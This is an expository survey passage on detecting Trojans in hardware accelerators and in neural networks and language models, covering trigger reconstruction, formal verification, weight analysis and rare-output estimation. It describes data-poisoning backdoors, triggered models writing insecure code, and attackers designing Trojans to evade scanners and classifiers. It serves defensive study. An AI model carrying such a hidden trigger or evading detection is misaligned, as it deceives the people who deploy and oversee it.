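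In simulations by Clements and Lao, Trojans that responded to internal activation values changed no predictions on ordinary test images in any scenario tried. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), Amgain, Lobo and colleagues judged logic testing impractical against their own Trojan because a neural network has so many possible states, but they did not try it.

### One test for every candidate

Neurons in a spiking neural network communicate through pulses called spikes, so a neuron's output over time is a string of 0s and 1s. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) studies a Trojan that activates when one neuron produces a particular string. Raptis, Kling and colleagues assume that the buyer has the trained network and its data but no netlist, which rules out methods such as MERO and TARMAC.

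The buyer can still use the network in software to compute an input that makes a chosen neuron produce a chosen string. This takes a few minutes per candidate, or about two minutes in the demonstration. For N neurons and strings of length d, the researchers put the number of inputs for exhaustive testing at

$$d \cdot N \cdot 2^d$$

Exhaustive coverage of 1,790 neurons with strings of up to ten steps would require about 18.33 million inputs. At two minutes each, computing them would take 70 years on one machine. Raptis and colleagues conclude that exhaustive coverage is impossible and that a practical tool would need statistical methods.

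The estimate is probably too high, even for a search with one input per candidate. A neuron has to rest after each spike. If the rest lasts one step, only 144 of the 1,024 ten-step strings can occur. The tester also needs to try only ten-step strings, because every shorter string appears at the end of one of them. That leaves 257,760 inputs, or about a year of computation, which the tester can divide among many machines. Each input also makes every neuron produce a string, so it tests many candidates at once.

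Even with these savings, testing soon becomes impractical as the strings get longer. With 30 steps there are 2.2 million possible strings per neuron, and computing inputs for all of them would take about 15,000 years. An attacker would also need to find an input, but for only one string.

Once triggered, this attack's payload is easy to detect because it makes the affected neuron fire permanently. In a trial on a programmable chip, the network's accuracy fell from 85% to 25%. A tester could therefore apply many candidate inputs in a row, then check the chip with ordinary data.

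### Triggers that count operations

Some Trojans are triggered by a count of the inputs the chip has processed, regardless of the data. Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut found that the built-in checks of FINN, a tool that generates dataflow accelerators from trained networks, could not detect such a Trojan. The checks compare the design with a golden reference, but they run a single input and then reset the design, so the count never gets past one.

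The researchers set their Trojan to activate on the fifth image. The most harmful version then stayed active and reduced accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on small colour photographs. Running five images in succession without a reset would have exposed this version.

The digit circuit processes about 738,000 images per second, so it would take 23 minutes to reach a higher count, such as one billion. The photograph circuit processes 1,995 per second and would need almost six days.

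### Checking the design by formal proof

Chen, Huang and colleagues used a trigger that combined a specific sequence of inputs with a delay. Seven days of simulation with randomly chosen images never activated it. They then used a commercial model checker to test whether the circuit followed two rules, that data used in a calculation must come from the chip's memory and that stored weights must not reach an output without passing through the calculation. The checker found all five Trojans, in 0.3 seconds on average, because each added a path that broke one of these rules.

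This speed is impressive, but the researchers wrote the rules by hand and knew which Trojans they had inserted. A Trojan that altered the arithmetic without adding a forbidden path would need different rules. Because the method works on the design's source code, it also can't find changes made later at the foundry.

A more general rule is that an accelerator's output for one input shouldn't depend on earlier inputs. Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, check this by comparing two copies of the same design, so they need no golden reference. Both copies receive the same inputs, but the solver can choose a different starting state for each. A Trojan's counter may already be full in one copy, so the length of the count doesn't matter. If the two copies can behave differently, the solver returns an example.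 The method found all the sequential Trojans in the accelerators on Trust-Hub.

Many image classifiers also treat each image separately, so the rule should apply to them if both copies hold the same weights. It would expose a counter like the one in the FINN experiment, but not the Trojan in the four-pixel example, because both copies would receive the pixels 9, 0, 9, 0 and give the same wrong answer.

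## Why these tests scale poorly to networks with millions of weights

A neural Trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker stores in a neural network's weights and triggers with a chosen kind of input. Tests of the accelerator chip don't reveal it, because the chip can do all its arithmetic correctly on weights that an attacker chose. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) gives the example of a company that buys a face-recognition network for access control from a seller who has trained it to accept a spy's face along with those of the people who are allowed in.

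*A Survey on Neural Trojans* (Liu, Mondal and colleagues) describes poisoning the training data as the usual way to plant such a Trojan. The attacker adds a few samples that contain the trigger and have the label the attacker wants, and the network learns to associate the two during ordinary training. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) also describes attacks that alter individual neurons or tamper with software libraries. It notes that a large network has redundant neurons whose function is hard to identify, which leaves room to hide a malicious one.

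### Rare conditions without a golden reference

Liu, Xie and Srivastava compare neural Trojans with hardware Trojans because both leave the output correct for almost every input and become active only under rare conditions. They also point out two differences, both of which make testing harder. A network only approximates the right answer, so an occasional mistake doesn't prove tampering. A buyer who could not have built the network also has no golden reference to compare it with.

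In logic testing, a single wrong output bit is enough to reject a chip, but a classifier makes mistakes even without a Trojan. One that is 98% accurate makes about 200 mistakes on 10,000 test images, and that number varies by chance between roughly 173 and 227 from one set of images to another. Five extra mistakes from a Trojan would go unnoticed.

A tester of an accelerator can calculate the exact output from the weights, but this doesn't work when the weights themselves may contain the Trojan. A second network trained on trusted data isn't a reliable reference either, because two networks that are each 98% accurate can disagree on up to 4% of inputs, or 400 of the 10,000 images, without either containing a Trojan.

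The buyer has an advantage over someone testing a chip from an untrusted foundry, because any Trojan is already in the file of weights, as it would be in a suspect netlist. The buyer can inspect the weights and run the network as often as necessary.

The 2017 experiments also included defences that don't require finding the trigger. The network classified handwritten digits, and over 99% of the trigger images, such as printed 4s, activated its Trojan. Further training on legitimate data cut this to below 6%, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 98% to 96%. A detector for unusual inputs caught 99.8% of the triggers but rejected 12.2% of legitimate images.

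Methods such as MERO and ND-ATPG try to find the trigger itself. In neural networks they face four obstacles, which are not equally serious: the amount of logic, the computation the search requires, the lack of a list of rare nodes, and the limits of solvers. Skeptics usually cite size.

### A million weights as gates

Jayasena and Mishra count 2,416 gates in the benchmark circuit c6288, which multiplies two 16-bit numbers. If each of a million weights had its own such multiplier, the multipliers alone would need 2.4 billion gates. That is about 4,900 times the 497,843 signals in the largest circuit on which they ran ND-ATPG.

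Estimating the number of gates from the number of weights can give too low a figure, because many image networks use each weight at thousands of positions. For example, a layer that slides 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, over a 224 × 224 colour image has only 1,728 weights but does 86.7 million multiplications per image. Building a separate circuit for each multiplication would take 209 billion gates.

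The estimate can also be too high, because an 8-bit multiplier needs about a quarter as many gates as a 16-bit one, and a multiplier for a fixed weight can be simpler still. But even a million 8-bit multipliers have about 1,200 times as many gates as ND-ATPG's largest circuit has signals.

The size of the netlist matters more for some methods than for others. A version of MERO for networks would not need the netlist, because MERO only runs the circuit and counts values, and a computer can multiply two numbers directly instead of simulating a multiplier's 2,416 gates.

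ATPG tools and satisfiability solvers need a logical description of the circuit, and their speed depends on its wiring as well as its size. Prasad and colleagues explained the success of ATPG by the small cut-width of practical circuits, which means that the gates can be placed in a row with few wires crossing any gap. In a layer of 1,000 neurons that each read the same 1,000 8-bit inputs, many wires must cross. If the gates are ordered by neuron, the 8,000 wires that carry the inputs run along the row. If they are ordered by input, the wires for 1,000 partial sums run along it instead. At a cut-width of 8,000, Prasad and colleagues' upper limit on search time is too high to be useful. The search might still be fast, but the main reason to expect that no longer applies.

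### The cost of flipping bits

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 colour values of 8 bits each, or 1,204,224 bits. MERO tries flipping every bit of every starting vector. With 100,000 starting images, that takes 120 billion forward passes (runs of the network from input to output).

With text, a tester could replace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because flipping individual bits would not be meaningful. The small language models in one recent study have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so a 1,000-token prompt has about 48.3 million possible single replacements.

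The times in the table are estimates for one chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. The image network is medium-sized and needs 8 billion operations per image. The language model has 8 billion weights and needs two operations per weight for each token.

| Search | Forward passes | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit flips, 100,000 images | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 111 days |
| Two-bit flips, 100,000 images | 7.3 × 10¹⁶ | 184,000 years |
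| One-token replacements, one prompt | 4.8 × 10⁷ | 89 days |
| One-token replacements, 100,000 prompts | 4.8 × 10¹² | 24,500 years |

A hundred chips could test the one-bit flips in the image network in 27 hours, for about $8,000 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Cost alone therefore doesn't rule out this kind of search for image networks. It very nearly does for language models, because a single long prompt takes almost as much computation as all 100,000 images.

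A search also needs a count to guide it, and it isn't clear what the program should count in a neural network. Suppose the trigger is a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in a corner of the image. The program has to set 384 bits to 1 to produce it. MERO keeps a flip only if more rare nodes take their rare values, so it would complete the square only if some similar count kept rising as more of the bits were set.

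### Nothing to put on the list

Chakraborty and colleagues' MERO algorithm starts with a list of rare nodes and the rare value of each. A neuron has no such value because its output is not limited to two values. It may be 0.37 for one image and 2.9 for the next.

The closest thing a neuron has to a binary value is whether its output is above 0 under ReLU, the common function that replaces negative totals with 0. A tester could list the neurons that are rarely above 0, but an attacker can build a trigger that depends on how large a value is, not just on whether it is positive.

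Another option is to call the highest 0.1% of each neuron's values rare. Every neuron is then on the list, with the same probability, whereas a rareness threshold of 0.2 on c2670 leaves out most of the nodes. Any such measurement also depends on the inputs, since a neuron that is inactive on random pixels may respond to half of all photographs.

Even a good list of neurons could miss the trigger, because a network can represent one feature across many neurons and use one neuron for many features. Suppose two neurons both respond to brightness. On ordinary images, each takes every value from 0 to 10, but the two are always nearly equal. A neuron in the next layer responds only when the first exceeds the second by more than 5. A trigger can activate it while giving each of the first two neurons an ordinary value, because only the difference between them is unusual. Among 1,000 neurons there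 are 499,500 pairs, and a neuron in the next layer can give all 1,000 a different weight, so the number of possible conditions is unlimited.

Circuits have a version of this problem in triggers that compare an input with a secret value, but these are one of several kinds of trigger. In a network, every neuron after the first layer responds to a weighted combination of other neurons, so such conditions are normal.

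The developers of the language model Gaperon-8B deliberately included a harmless Trojan that makes it switch from English to French after a sequence of nine Latin tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger's effect through the layers. In the middle of the network, the signal runs at right angles to the directions that normally represent the language of the text. Simple classifiers trained to identify the language from the activations still label it English there, so a tester using them to look for an unexpected switch to French would not find one until the later layers.

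Sparse autoencoders may come closest to supplying the missing list. They are additional networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Most features are usually inactive, so being active is their natural rare value. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used such features in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights to separate prompts with a language-switching trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

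In that study, however, the researchers knew the trigger and could look for features that responded to it. If a tester trains an autoencoder on ordinary text, the trigger will appear rarely or not at all, and the autoencoder may never learn a matching feature. The study also found that a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour. Some features did produce text in the other language when the researchers activated them without the trigger, so a tester could also activate each feature in turn and look for strange output. This test would still work only if the autoencoder had learned the right feature.

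### Proving that no trigger exists

A solver could in principle work without a list. Programs called neural network verifiers take a network, a set of inputs and a property the outputs should have. They either prove that the property holds for every input in the set or return a counterexample.

For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, like detecting a single stuck-at fault in a circuit. One can see why by turning a logical formula into a network. The condition "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" fails only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. For inputs of 0 and 1, the neuron

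$$\max(0,\; x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

outputs 1 in exactly that case and 0 otherwise. A sum over one such neuron per condition counts the conditions that fail. Because a network also accepts fractions as inputs, each variable needs a second term,

$$\max(0, x) - \max(0, 2x - 1)$$

which, for x between 0 and 1, is zero only at the two ends. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes both sums zero. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such formula quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

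*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools gave the right answer for all 100 networks built from formulas in this way, with up to 100 variables. As with ATPG, practical results are a better guide than the worst case.

The competition's 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, including these:

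| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that the property covers | Problems solved by the winning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | every state within set bounds, 2–6 inputs | 12 of 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million, many of them zero | a whole square, 2 inputs | 32 of 32 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | small changes to given images | 36 of 45 |
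| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | small changes to given images | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | changes to pixels of given images | 18 of 18 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, handled a network with 138 million parameters, so the number of weights isn't a fixed barrier. The size of the input space to cover matters at least as much. The only networks in the table that a tool checked over a whole region, rather than near particular images, have two to six inputs. On the traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties.

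A proof about small changes to an image covers only a tiny fraction of the inputs a Trojan could use as triggers. In one benchmark, each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image may move up or down by one level out of 256. Each value can then take at most three levels, so the proof covers about one in 10⁵⁹³² of all possible images. A trigger such as a white square in the corner changes a few pixels by far more than one level, so the proof does not cover it. The tester could check for such squares directly by letting 16 pixels take any colour, but would have to repeat the check for every position, photograph and trigger shape.

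Running time is also a problem for some networks that researchers have trained specifically for provable stability, and a seller who has hidden a Trojan has no reason to make a network easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 checks on six of these specially trained networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 checks overall, and on 14% of the checks for one network.

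### Following the gradient

The strongest argument against this pessimism is that networks, unlike logic circuits, are differentiable, so a tester can calculate how much a slight change to each input would raise or lower a given output. One backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes, gives this slope for all 150,528 colour values at once, whereas MERO would need a separate run for each change.

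Slopes also show when a guess is partly right. A 128-bit comparison outputs 0 whether 5 or 127 bits match, so the tester can't tell when a guess is close. In a network whose trigger is a white square, half of the square often raises the score of the attacker's chosen label a little, and the search can follow that rise.

Wang and colleagues used this idea in 2019 in Neural Cleanse, an early method for reconstructing triggers. For each label t, it looks for a small patch that makes the network f assign that label to any image x:

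$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\Delta),\, t\big)\big] + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here Δ is the patch's colours and m is a mask that sets where the patch covers the image. The loss L is low when the network outputs t, and the last term keeps the mask small. Every label has some patch that makes the network output it, but the patch for a Trojan's label should be unusually small. If nine labels of a digit classifier need patches of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs 12, the tenth is suspect. The search doesn't need a list of rare nodes, because it looks for a label with an unusually small patch instead.

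A tester can also use a reconstructed trigger to repair the network. As *BadLLM-TG* (2026) explains, the tester can add the trigger to ordinary samples, keep their correct labels and train the network on them until it stops responding to the trigger.

The same paper describes two difficulties with text. A language model may have no short list of labels to go through, and the search can't change words by small amounts. Researchers often work around the second difficulty by optimising a "soft" token, a list of numbers that doesn't have to match any real word, and then looking for real tokens nearby.

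*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a gradient search that compares a suspect text-search model with a clean one. It uses one soft token and runs 120 steps with 32 questions per step, for 3,840 questions in total. Testing single-token replacements in one long prompt would take 48.3 million runs. Gradients therefore remove most of the computation, but this version needs a clean model for comparison, which the buyer of a network usually lacks.

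### Recovering triggers from language models

Recent experiments show that reconstruction can work on models with billions of weights, at least for short triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) planted Trojans that make a model's answers longer and so more expensive. It then tried to recover the triggers with CSO, a method from *CSO-LLM* (2026), and with a baseline called ML. These are the results for the larger models on one of two data sets:

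| Trigger | CSO, Qwen3-8B | ML, Qwen3-8B | CSO, Gemma3-12B | ML, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (1 token) | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| "Briefly" or a synonym (2 tokens) | 19/20 | 0/20 | 17/20 | 0/20 |
| "Tell me seriously" (3 tokens) | 27/30 | 9/30 | 24/30 | 7/30 |

CSO did about as well on these models as on versions with about a tenth of the weights, so model size wasn't the main difficulty. Trigger length was the main difficulty, at least for the baseline. *CSO-LLM* reports the same pattern for several older methods, which recovered a one-token trigger in some settings but did much worse on the three-token one.

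The totals of 10, 20 and 30 match the number of tokens in each trigger, so they may count recovered tokens over ten runs instead of complete triggers. If so, 24 out of 30 could mean as few as four complete triggers in ten runs.

The one-token result is also less impressive than it looks, because a tester could try every token in the 48,262-token vocabulary on ten long prompts in about 21 hours, using the same chip and 8-billion-weight model as before. Trying all three-token sequences on one prompt would take about 570,000 years, so recovering those requires a good search. The search can build a phrase token by token only if part of the phrase already has some effect.

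Blind search soon becomes hopeless as triggers get longer. The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B is nine tokens long, and there are about 10⁴² sequences of that length. Guessing it is as hard as guessing a 140-bit secret value, which is slightly wider than the comparison in the AES Trojan.

A tester may not need to find the exact sequence. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original triggers also activated the Trojans it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A poisoned network doesn't learn to match the trigger exactly unless the attacker deliberately trains it to. More inputs will therefore activate the Trojan, although the word the search finds may not be the one the attacker uses.

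Other methods look for the trigger in the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses the weights of a fine-tuned model to score every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary Trojans, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method needs no clean data and no earlier examples of poisoned models. But it failed on all 16 models when the researchers acted as an attacker who knew which parts of the model it examines, and hiding the trigger from it didn't make the Trojan less effective. The two architectures were also small, and one of them, SmolLM2-360M, has 360 million weights.

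Netlist checks such as FANCI did well until attackers designed Trojans to evade them. Tests for Trojans in neural networks face a similar problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers weight analysis and trigger reconstruction in separate chapters, and an attacker can prepare for either method.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The scanner has the suspect model generate text, looks for fragments that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. On models that write insecure code when triggered, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six cases.

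The scanner is likely to work best when the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a Trojan that responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the trigger's subject, and it wouldn't have activated the Trojan. The researchers didn't run the full scanner, and 512 samples is few. At the same rate, 50,000 samples would contain about 100 related texts. But no particular phrase sets off this Trojan, so those texts may contain no repeated fragment to find.

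*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains poisoned models to name their own triggers when prompted.

A defender can also wait for the trigger instead of searching for it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's activations to detect when it was about to misbehave. They ranked a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. This approach protects a model in use, as the 2017 detector for unusual images did, but an attacker who knows the classifier may be able to train the Trojan to evade it.

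### Estimating the chance of a rare output

Another line of research asks how likely a bad output is, without necessarily finding an input that causes it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the task as estimating

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

where D is a distribution of inputs, M is the model, and C is 1 when the output has the property of interest. With n random inputs, a tester can measure probabilities well above 1/n. Below that, the count is almost always zero, and the result is the same for 10⁻¹⁰ as for 10⁻²⁰. Random test vectors have the same weakness when a tester uses them to find rare nodes.

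Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, divide one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method, GA-AMLS, works on the activations just before the model chooses its next token. It scores each set of activations by how far the target token is behind the top-ranked one. It discards the sets that are furthest behind, copies the rest, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats until the target token ranks first. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round. If a tenth survives each time, nine rounds correspond to a probability of 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 samples per round, that takes thousands of samples instead of billions, plus the extra steps for the random changes.

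The method was tested on models with one, two and four layers and on target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values came from earlier work that ran 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs for each of eight distributions. Even with that many inputs, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times, so its reference value is uncertain by about half.

Methods that searched for input text that would produce the rarest tokens often found none, and estimated those tokens' probability as zero. GA-AMLS rarely had this problem, and its estimates were closest to the truth overall on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. QLD, an earlier method that recombines parts of recorded activations, tended to overestimate, but it did better when underestimates counted for more. Someone looking for Trojans might prefer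 QLD, because missing a Trojan can do much more harm than the extra work caused by a false alarm.

These methods are still far from a test for Trojans. The tester has to name the unwanted token in advance, whereas a Trojan may produce insecure code or false answers that no single token identifies. GA-AMLS generates activations from a fitted distribution, and there may be no text that produces them. Triggers can also be much rarer than the events in the experiment. Nine uniformly random tokens match a given nine-token trigger with a probability of about 10⁻⁴², 33 orders of magnitude below the rarest of those events.

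### Triggers that no efficient test can find

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, if unforgeable digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier such that no efficient tester who can only run the clean and backdoored versions will find an input on which they differ. Gradients don't help, because the tester sees only outputs. A real buyer is in a weaker position than this tester, because the buyer has no clean version to use as a golden reference.

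Access to the weights helps the tester, but some results still favour the attacker. *TrojanNet* describes a way to hide one network inside another while the outer network works normally, and offers a proof that detecting the hidden network is computationally infeasible. A forum post about the paper summarises this as NP-hardness. If the proof shows only NP-hardness, it concerns only the worst case, and a typical hidden network could still be easy to find.
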